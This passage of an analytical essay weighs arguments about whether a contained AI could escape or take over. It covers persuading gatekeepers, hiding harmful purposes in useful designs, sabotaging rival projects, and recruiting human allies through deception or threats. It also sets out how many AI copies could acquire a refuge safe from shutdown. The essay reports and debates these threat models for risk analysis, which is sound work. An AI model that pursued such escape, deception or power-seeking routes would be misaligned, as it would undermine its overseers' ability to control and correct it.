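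Because a human plays the AI, the experiment could understate or overstate the risk from a real one. Its defenders say that if a person can sometimes win in two hours, a superintelligence with months should do far better. A superintelligence could also make more tempting offers, such as real cures for diseases, which the human player can only pretend to have. But the gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a person and that nothing would happen if they gave in, so they lacked the best reasons to refuse. Nobody knows whether the missing temptations or the missing reasons to refuse matter more.

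### One gatekeeper or many

Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's suggestion that prisons are a counterexample to the whole argument, because they work. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, and very few get out that way. A prisoner who persuades one guard still has to get past the others, and the guard faces punishment for helping.

Suppose an AI has an even chance of persuading any one operator. If three operators must all agree to release it, and its chances with each are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.5³, or about 13 per cent. If its chance with each operator is only 1 per cent, the probability of release is one in a million.

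Repeated attempts, however, make success more likely. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of talking its way past a lone operator in any one conversation, its chance of succeeding at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent for a hundred conversations. A laboratory that relies on lone operators could therefore have a serious problem even if nearly all of them refuse nearly all of the time.

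Neither calculation is reliable, because the chances are not independent. An argument that works on one operator may work on the next, and the first convert can help to persuade the others. Still, the prison example shows a gap in the persuasion version. The experiment gives one person the power to release the AI and tests whether they will use it, but laboratories can choose not to give anyone that power. In the "frustrating" game, the gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy, saying that the law forbade a test or that somebody else had to approve it. According to the AI player, this made everything take three times as long, and time ran out.

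### From release to takeover

In the games, some people felt sure that nothing anyone typed could make them release an AI, but they released one within hours, even though only a human was playing the AI. A laboratory therefore should not treat an operator's confidence as a safeguard. The games can't show how often trained staff would give in, and they have almost no bearing on whether an AI could take over.

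The older arguments also depend on an escape to get that far. Vinge's prisoner uses advice to get free. The humans in *That Alien Message* persuade the creatures to connect them to a network, and gain their power afterwards. Persuasion is only a means of escape in both stories, so neither challenges the premise that an AI must escape to take over.

The persuasion version works without escape only if the bolder part of Yudkowsky's claim is true, that an AI could take over a human mind. An operator whose mind had been taken over would do whatever the AI wanted, not just let it out. But the AI would have only that operator's powers. A laboratory engineer can copy files and order equipment, but can't command an army. The AI would have to reach many more people, or a few very powerful ones, and keep control of them while their colleagues, rivals and families noticed that something was wrong.

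SoundLogic's experience suggests that keeping people persuaded is harder than persuading them in the first place. Asked after the game whether releasing the AI had been the right decision, SoundLogic said no, after a fair bit of thought, and described having gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase". Brief persuasion is enough for an escape, because the operator can't call the AI back once it has gone. An AI that stayed contained and acted through its operators would need them to remain convinced for months or years. One player's change of mind is weak evidence, but it is the only evidence from these games on how long persuasion lasts.

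The rule about blueprints obscures how much an AI could gain without being released. The AI player in the "frustrating" game lost because the gatekeeper never agreed to release the AI. But by the end, the gatekeeper had given it access to the medical databases of 500 leading US hospitals and to round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had allowed nanobots to be released into the atmosphere. A real laboratory that did all this would have gained little by keeping its AI in the box.

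In Byzantine Laser's thread, one contributor pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners without holding the keys to the cells, and suggested that the person who talks to an AI should be equally unable to free it. Arenamontanus agreed that this would help, but replied that the person might not need keys, because they could run a program for the AI on an internet-connected computer, follow innocent-looking advice, or build something it had designed.

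## The case that operators need not be persuaded of anything

A gatekeeper in the AI-box game can accept a dangerous blueprint, keep the AI locked up and still win. A real laboratory would want the blueprint, because people build very capable AI systems to get designs, code and advice they can use. The useful-answer version of the channel argument relies on that demand.

### Alice

Yudkowsky set out this argument with Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (2025) begins with a container that would work, in which the computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is ever allowed near them. The AI inside couldn't hurt anybody, but it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything either, so nobody would have a reason to build it.

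Suppose the AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, whose employers hope she will come back with technology no human could have invented. If no human could have invented it, Alice probably can't follow all of it. She orders the parts, mixes the chemicals and runs the programs, often without fully understanding what they are for, so the AI can act in the physical world through her.

The argument doesn't require the AI to change Alice's mind about anything. She came to work intending to build what the AI designed, and her employer pays her to do so. Her colleagues have no reason to step in, because as far as they can see she is doing her job well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often mistake this argument for the claim that a clever AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They think it probably could, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

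A strong-willed gatekeeper is therefore no defence. Alice could refuse everything, as a gatekeeper in the AI-box game can, but that would have the same effect as the concrete. She needs to be able to tell a safe design from a harmful one, and stubbornness doesn't give her that ability. Neither does the screening that the containment researchers recommended for people who deal with an AI directly. Screening might weed out people who take bribes, but Alice would build the same machine even if she were honest.

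Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that using an AI means letting it affect the world, which gives up the safety of containing it. This is too absolute, because answers differ widely in how much influence they give the AI. An AI that recommends one of two known medicines has much less influence than one that designs a new factory. The danger also depends on the gap between what operators can build and what they can understand or check before using it.

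The AI has difficulties of its own. A design with a hidden purpose must also do the job Alice wanted, or she will throw it away. If the AI can see the outside world only through her reports, it may have to predict how a complicated device will behave in a place it has never observed directly. One device is also unlikely to be enough for a takeover unless it is extraordinarily powerful. These difficulties shrink as the AI becomes more capable and people ask it for more, but they are easy to overlook in the story of Alice.

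### Proteins and code

Some laboratories already do part of Alice's job by making proteins that an AI designed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could use reasoning and code to design the structures and sequences of binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Somebody then made the proteins, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

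An experiment at Anthropic shows more clearly how work can be divided between an AI and people. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models 16 target proteins, about 16,000 words of general instructions and a budget for cloud computing. The models read about each target, chose where on its surface a binder should attach, ran the design software and returned 30 ranked designs per target. The human operator watched the accounts, approved access requests that had no scientific content and restarted crashed sessions. Two outside laboratories then made the designs exactly as delivered, without knowing which model each design came from or how highly the model had ranked it.

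One target clumped and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27 per cent) bound. For a target called RBX1, Claude produced 28 binders from 90 designs, whereas a recent open competition had produced 9 from 245. A laboratory that wants to bind RBX1 therefore has a good reason to make Claude's designs without anyone persuading it.

The designs were chains of 50 to 120 amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 is one choice out of 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, compared with one out of two for a yes-or-no answer. Most of the possible chains would do nothing useful, so the designer has far fewer than 10¹³⁰ useful options. Even so, the technicians see only the chain they have to make, not the alternatives the model rejected or why it rejected them.

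But they had more protection than Alice does. People had picked the targets and knew what kind of molecule to expect. Some of the tests also checked whether the designs stuck to an unrelated protein. Nearly three quarters of the designs failed, so nobody could sensibly have relied on one without testing it.

Software gives AI systems a more direct way to act, because code takes effect as soon as somebody runs it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, noted that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase, according to a company figure reported in The Straits Times (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Engineers can read code more easily than technicians can read a string of amino acids. But companies use AI to write code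 partly to save engineers' time, and they would lose much of that saving if engineers had to study every line.

These examples show that the route exists and that people take it for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. They do not show any AI using it for a hostile purpose. The researchers wanted binders, and some of the designs worked. We can use the share of a company's code that an AI writes to estimate how much influence a misaligned AI could have, but not to determine whether the AI is misaligned.

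### How containment can stop mattering

Yudkowsky and Soares's first answer to the question in their title is "They won't." They recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics assumed nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Since then, companies have connected AIs to the internet, let them run code and given them access to people's email. If developers never build a box, it matters less that Alice would make one useless.

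In his 2016 essay *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could come to act autonomously in any of several ways, so blocking one leaves the rest open. The AI might escape, its makers might release it, or it might stay contained while people do what it recommends.

Sotala is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about preventing escape. Cautious designers might be able to give an AI some motivation to stay contained and also surround it with safeguards. But those safeguards protect people only if the AI's makers want to keep it contained, and they might have many reasons not to.

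Profit is the most obvious reason operators might give an AI power without being persuaded to. A company could put a capable AI in charge of part of its business because it works faster than the staff, handles more information and doesn't engage in office politics. Competitors would then have to do the same or fall behind. Fear of an expensive malfunction might hold back established companies, but this would give start-ups an opening. To show how much risk businesses accept, Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Other firms kept trusting algorithms with enormous sums.

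Release for profit has since become so normal that hardly anyone would call it release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, advertises that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and install software. Customers pay for an AI that acts in the world, so OpenAI would have nothing to sell if it contained the model strictly. The company does keep the weights, so it can still shut the model down.

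Somebody might also release an AI on principle. Philosophers have asked whether machines could have moral rights, and people who think they could might regard confining an AI as wrong. Sotala suggests that a designer could come to see an AI as something like a child who deserves freedom, even if the designer knew it could not suffer.

Misplaced confidence seems to me the easiest mistake for a careful laboratory to make.

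A laboratory might think its AI is too weak to be dangerous, or that the AI shares human values and would not want to harm anyone. Either belief could be correct, and releasing a harmless AI is not a failure. But a laboratory that followed the containment plans of 2016 and 2017 would release its AI as soon as it was satisfied with the test results, whether or not the results were right.

A dying person, or a government about to lose a war, might be desperate enough to release an AI they knew was dangerous. If they cared mainly about their own survival, even a small chance of rescue would be better than near-certain death. Everyone else would share the danger without having a say. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala adds criminals and terrorists, who might release an AI because they want the damage it could do.

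### Following advice by habit

An AI that nobody releases might still end up making the decisions. Sotala points out that the people who approve its recommendations may lack the time, knowledge, motivation or confidence to check them. They might check everything at first, but after a few hundred good recommendations, checking starts to look like a waste of time, and a junior employee who questions the AI has to explain why this case is different.

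A misaligned AI could give good advice for years and bad advice only when a great deal depended on it, so its record would look perfect until then. Laplace's rule of succession shows why it is tempting to trust such a record. If an adviser has been right n times out of n, and we knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the rule puts the chance that it will be right next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 correct answers, that is 99 per cent. But the rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, and a case with much higher stakes may not be.

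Fear of blame strengthens the habit of following an AI's advice. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom Sotala cites, observed that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter because this protects them if something goes wrong. Following an AI could protect them even better, because officials who wrongly overrule it are personally at fault, while those who wrongly follow it have done what everyone else would have done.

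Sotala gives the example of a robot that detects snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust it enough to fire wherever it points, the robot is in effect choosing their targets. Giving it a gun of its own would change little except that a human would no longer pull the trigger.

To show how habit could lead to takeover, Sotala imagines that Google starts to base its strategy on advice from a confined AI. The advice makes the company richer and more powerful, so managers keep following it, even as it becomes more questionable. The AI also writes code that is hard to understand and that quietly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. Google becomes the world's dominant power while the AI is still officially confined. This is a story rather than a forecast, and it depends on more than habit, because Google's engineers also have to run code they don't understand, which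 puts them in the same position as Alice.

### The most capable systems stay inside

When Sotala wrote the 2016 essay, researchers left their AIs unconfined because they reasonably believed the systems were nowhere near general intelligence. Companies now have much more capable systems and use them internally. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some may never be sold.

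AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so automating their work is attractive. A company that succeeds can build its next system faster, use that system to automate more research, and pull further ahead. Keeping its best system private also stops competitors from learning what the system can do. An AI hidden from the public may therefore have more influence over the future of AI than any product on the market.

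Stix and colleagues worry that a company might unknowingly use a scheming AI for its research, perhaps even its safety research. The AI could gain access and resources through its normal work. Its weights would never have to leave the company, so the AI would count as under control the whole time by Leike's test, which is whether the model runs on its owner's servers. If the AI were also helping to build its successor, it might be able to pass on its goals.

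Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use these systems. Anthropic's figure for code makes part of the scenario more realistic, especially since the company also reports that Claude speeds up development of the next model. But the figure doesn't show how carefully people review that work. An internal AI might be closely supervised, or a few busy engineers might be approving whatever it writes.

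### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand some decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. If an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person can, insisting on human control might lead to avoidable deaths.

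Mills quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old company slide that came out during litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Whatever its author meant, the phrase describes an AI that is both contained and in power.

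Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei rejected the Axios account. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its story.

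Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is real, since a self-driving car doesn't set the speed limit, but people who get used to delegating tasks can end up delegating governance too. The managers in Sotala's story hand an AI one task after another, each for a sensible reason, and without their ever deciding to be governed by it, the tasks come to include deciding what the company should do.

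Other people in the industry seem to expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus", and he urged his audience to reject it in the lecture that became *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said people share it because they have "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI but could see no other option once superintelligence arrived.

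Sotala's list of motives omits resignation, which could weaken containment as much as any motive on it. Someone who thinks a handover is bound to happen has little reason to put up with inconvenient restrictions in the meantime. But one anonymous employee and some reported conversations are too little evidence to show how common the attitude is. The dispute also shows that powerful people would object to a handover, at least in public. It is evidence about what people might choose to do with AI, and has no bearing on whether any AI would misuse the authority it was given.

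### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose that a laboratory has one very capable AI, and that over some period there are four ways for it to gain influence its makers can't control. The numbers are invented to show how the argument works:

- The AI escapes through a technical flaw: 5 per cent.
- It persuades an operator to release it: 5 per cent.
- People act on a harmful output without recognising the harm: 10 per cent.
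- Its makers release it voluntarily: 50 per cent.

If the four routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50), or about 59 per cent. Perfect containment, with every technical flaw removed, would eliminate the first route but wouldn't change the probabilities of the other three.

| Route that the laboratory closes | Chance that at least one remaining route occurs |
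|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Escape | 57% |
| Persuasion | 57% |
| Harmful output | 55% |
| Voluntary release | 19% |

Perfect containment lowers the total risk by only two percentage points, mainly because the example puts the chance of voluntary release at 50 per cent. If that chance were 2 per cent, the total would be about 20 per cent, and perfect containment would lower it to 16, removing a fifth of the risk. The example shows that containment does little when makers are likely to release the AI anyway, but it gives no reason to think that they are.

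The calculation assumes that the four events are independent, but a careless laboratory might be more likely to suffer all of them, so they would tend to happen together. The total would be 50 per cent if the events overlapped as much as possible and 70 per cent if no two could happen together. Containment could also change the chances of the other events. If a perfect container made the AI so inconvenient to use that the chance of voluntary release rose from 50 to 55 per cent, the total would rise to 62 per cent despite the better containment. On the other hand, a laboratory that took containment seriously might also train its operators better and be slower to release anything.

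More importantly, the sum treats all four events as equally bad. A voluntarily released AI might be safe, and its makers might be able to switch it off if it wasn't. An escaped AI has shown that it will act against its makers' wishes. If 20 per cent of escapes led to takeover but only 1 per cent of voluntary releases did, escape would contribute about 1 percentage point of takeover risk and release only half a point, even though release was ten times as likely. But a voluntary release could also be more likely than an escape to lead to takeover. Sotala notes that an AI on the run has to find resources while avoiding its makers, whereas an AI they have put in charge of a corporation can use the corporation's resources.

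All of this is only the first step in a takeover. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in a disjunctive model, where any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model, where all the conditions must hold, it is at most as likely as the least likely one. Estimating the risk of a takeover requires both kinds of model. Any one of several routes might give an AI influence, but the AI must also be misaligned, turn its influence into control over humanity's future, and keep that control when people try to take it back. If one in twenty of the cases in the example went that far, the 59 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent.

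Sotala treats these later steps as a separate question with several possible answers. An earlier essay in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, including gradually making up more and more of the economy. Having more routes makes the later steps more likely too, but nobody can work out how much more likely by counting the routes.

### Are people free to stop?

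The obvious objection is that people can stop following advice. Alice can put down her tools, and a company can dismiss an adviser, even one that has always been right. The adviser then loses its influence, whereas an escaped copy of an AI keeps running whatever its makers decide. A takeover means control that people can't take back, so following an AI's advice is not a takeover as long as they can stop.

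This is a good objection, and pointing to habit doesn't answer it, because people have habits they could give up tomorrow. Defenders of the useful-answer version have to explain how people could lose the ability to stop, or fail to use it until it was too late.

One reason operators might not intervene is that they don't know there is anything to stop. Knight Capital could hardly overlook a loss of $440 million, but Alice might not realize she had built a harmful device if it did everything she had asked of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People in that position would still have the right to overrule their machines, but no way to tell when they should.

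Operators might also have too little time to make a meaningful decision. Sotala cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. The operators of some of these systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. An operator who doubts the computer has to weigh that doubt against the risk of letting a missile through.

Stopping an AI can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to its plans. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how large numbers of users demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI turned it off. The model was known for flattering its users, and the demand surprised some of the company's researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a hint of what an AI could achieve if it were trying to win supporters. OpenAI was still free to retire the model, but it soon restored it for paying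 users and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, about six months after users objected.

Competition makes the problem harder. Each company may be free to give up its AI adviser, but one that does so alone could lose business to those that keep theirs, so it is very difficult for all of them to stop. Governments could solve this by setting the same limits for everyone. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) rejects the idea that more intelligent machines must end up in charge, on the grounds that people, institutions and legislators can choose how to balance efficiency, safety and individual autonomy. That is a good answer to people who are resigned to machines taking charge, provided that the choice is made early enough. As AIs do more of the work, fewer people remain who could do it without them, and every year of successful advice makes the choice harder.

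## The case that influence falls far short of takeover

Sceptics about AI takeover can accept much of what the channel arguments claim, because influence can fall far short of control. A lobbyist who wins over one senator has influence, and so does a novelist with millions of readers, but neither can cancel an election. Similarly, a contained AI might persuade an operator, or hide something harmful in a useful design, and still be very far from controlling humanity's future.

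### Why physicists are not in charge

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that, by that definition, heads of state would be the most intelligent people alive. Stalin would be the most intelligent person in history. People who worry about superintelligence usually imagine something more like a gifted physicist, and physicists don't have that kind of power.

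Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, yet Britain built an empire partly because it had so many people like him. Humanity as a whole likewise had little more power than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and pulled ahead only after accumulating tools, knowledge and ways of organising.

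This is a strong argument against the idea that a clever enough mind could conquer the world from a terminal. It is much weaker against an AI that people trust, such as Sotala's corporate adviser, whose advice has never been wrong, because on this view trust is a large part of power. Patel also accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. One reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could work together and combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

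Even if AI systems gained power, people might not lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether this would disempower humans. Money counts as power here because it is useful for many goals. But a company run by an AI could become very rich while people could still tax, regulate or close it.

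### Obstacles outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the sceptical position furthest, beginning with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts, which they split into capability and power. A very capable AI can have little power if people choose not to connect it to anything important.

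A new AI method has to become a product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that many of these limits are external to AI systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

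A plan for takeover would meet similar obstacles. If an AI has designed a revolutionary factory, somebody still has to find the money, buy the land, order the machines and work out why the first version fails. Faster thinking shortens the design stage but not a six-month wait for parts, and every delay gives people time to ask what the factory is for. Not all of these obstacles would slow a hostile AI, however. Someone building a weapon in secret wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval, as a drug company must, but physical trials would still slow them down.

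If an AI needs a long time to get round its controls, people have time to respond. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligence would not by itself let an AI get round them quickly. The AI would have to find a flaw, obtain the information and the means to exploit it, and act before anyone took countermeasures. Whether it could do so depends on how the particular system is built. The paper holds that limits on what a superintelligence can do would still matter even if, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued, it could infer a great deal from very little evidence.

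Narayanan and Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology, writing that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments on persuasion can begin to test that prediction.

Other institutions have their own rules, which an AI can't change by persuading one person. Many doctors use AI to transcribe notes, and some use it for a second opinion, but malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from letting it make their decisions. This partly answers the worry that people will follow an AI's advice by habit, but only in professions with strict rules. Managers who take an AI's advice on business strategy, for example, don't need a license.

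Other AIs could also help people resist a takeover. The strength needed to conquer the world rises as everyone else gets stronger, so an AI that could overpower today's governments might have no chance against governments whose own AIs guard their networks and check suspicious designs. This protection depends on the defending AIs staying on people's side. An AI might also gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, because war destroys resources and the AI could lose.

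### Sceptical claims that AI has overtaken

Many sceptics have also argued that AI is too weak to be dangerous, but that argument has become much harder to defend. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to scepticism but thinks that a responsible sceptic can't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that progress is about to stall. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI systems also found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software that year, which matters more directly for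 containment.

Some sceptics' arguments still depend on AI being limited. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, that answers the arguments that require a superintelligence, but not those about very large numbers of less capable AIs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, because they expect its effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. But in their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they also wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Williams cites a 2026 assessment by the research organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025,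 and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. People are still involved in improving the models, but the field no longer looks nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the same guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives. In a note on Anthropic's measurements of AI development, he adds that people needn't supervise every task as long as the whole process keeps enough points for oversight. Fully closed-loop self-improvement could leave too few of them. For now, he finds software engineering reassuring, because many teams whose code is nearly all written by AI still need engineers and release software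 only moderately faster.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects might be gradual only at first. Williams thinks even the strongest sceptical arguments show only that change will be slower and smaller than believers in imminent superintelligence expect. A slower route to takeover would still give people more chances to block it, provided they used the time.

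### The steps from one operator to takeover

Suppose that an AI has influenced one operator, either by persuasion or through a useful answer. Several things must then go the AI's way before the result is a takeover:

1. The operator acts. The operator must have the access, skill and money to do what the AI needs, and must do it before having second thoughts or discovering a hidden flaw.
2. Other people fail to stop it. Colleagues, security staff, the police and any AIs working for them must miss what is happening, misunderstand it or respond too late.
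3. Resources build up. The operator's help must bring the AI more money, computing power or helpers than it uses up. Otherwise its influence ends when the operator changes jobs.
4. Some of those resources become safe from shutdown. There must be computers running the AI that nobody is both able and willing to turn off.
5. The AI overcomes resistance. Once governments and armies understand what is happening, the AI must be able to defeat them, deter them or make them unable to act, and must keep that position permanently.

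If each step had a 50 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but sceptics and believers who disagree only moderately about each step can disagree widely about the total. An AI good enough to get past one step is also more likely to get past the next.

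A failed takeover attempt could also protect people by alerting them to the danger. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) considers whether accidents could lead humanity to ban more powerful AI. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States for decades although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no small technical change could have prevented it. Small accidents are the most likely kind, but they are less likely to persuade people that a ban is needed.

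Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about warnings. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, they write that companies have seen AIs plan to steal their own weights and have found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the test being contrived. Turning off a data centre also means giving up revenue.

People don't have to prevent AI from improving in order to stay ahead of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the contest as a gap:

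G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If AI capabilities grow faster than control, G rises, but that doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate. Suppose control starts at 50 and gains 2 points a year, while AI starts at 10 and gains 5. AI would take more than thirteen years to close the 40-point gap. These numbers are invented, and neither quantity has a unit of measurement, so we can't use the formula to work out how much time people have. The paper also warns that AI systems that don't surpass humans at everything can still create difficult control problems if people deploy enough of them.

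### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the fullest reply to the sceptics, which relies on there being large numbers of AIs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that are no more intelligent than people and can each do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. He asks whether they could overthrow humanity, not whether they would want to.

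Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation transformative AI would need. He assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough for:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 317 million years

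Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run about 317 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population of roughly 5 billion, and over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, which could bring their number into the billions.

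The estimate depends on training taking enormously more computation than running. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. With the central figure and the same amount of training computation, there would be about 32 million copies. He notes that using the central assumptions throughout would raise the total, because training would also take more computation. The number running at once also depends on how long training took. If the developer spread the training over two years, the same computers could run only about half as many copies at a time.

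The estimate also leaves out practical obstacles. In 2021, a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing has been getting cheaper, but a project near that scale would probably involve a government, and rival governments might try to copy or sabotage it. The copies of the AI would also need useful work. A commodity trading firm that received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy before most of them could do anything. AIs could supervise other AIs, and research may be fairly easy to divide up, but a design becomes a product only after people have built it, tested it and found customers. The developer might have only a year or two to do this before competitors had similar systems.

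These gaps make the dates and the number of copies doubtful, but they don't refute the main argument, which could work with far fewer copies. Cappelen and colleagues call the same danger "supernumerosity" and argue that millions of human-level AIs in control of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems could threaten humanity without any superintelligence. This is a good answer to the objection that physicists don't run the world, because a huge, well-coordinated population with the skills of scientists, engineers and traders would have much more influence than one physicist.

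Karnofsky also addresses each step between influence and takeover. AIs could recruit human allies through deception or threats, or by honestly promising to treat them better once in charge. They could give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property. Most of the AIs would behave well most of the time, so scattered incidents would not make the world stop using them. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together. Once the AIs had a secure base, they could build military equipment, develop weapons or break into other computer systems.

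The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AIs all cooperate. Karnofsky openly assumes this, and it rules out one of the sceptics' best defences in advance. He answers the idea of a balance of power between companies and governments by saying that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. That is true if the AIs are all on the same side. If half of them continue to help people, people also have hundreds of millions of tireless workers, and they still control the armies and the power stations.

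### A place safe from shutdown

The AIs in this story are seriously vulnerable because people could attack or turn off the relatively few places that contain most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore has them acquire one or more "AI headquarters", property they control where they can safely run servers and factories. This looks a lot like the escape premise, since it seems to imply that an AI must get away from its makers before it can win.

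Whether it is depends on how the AI gets the headquarters:

| How the AI gets a refuge | Where the AI runs | Who could still turn it off | Has it escaped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies secretly copy its weights to servers they rent | Rented servers | The allies, the server company or the state | Yes |
| Allies use it as paying customers | Its maker's servers | Its maker | No |
| It disguises what it is doing | Its maker's servers | Its maker, after noticing | Only from monitoring |
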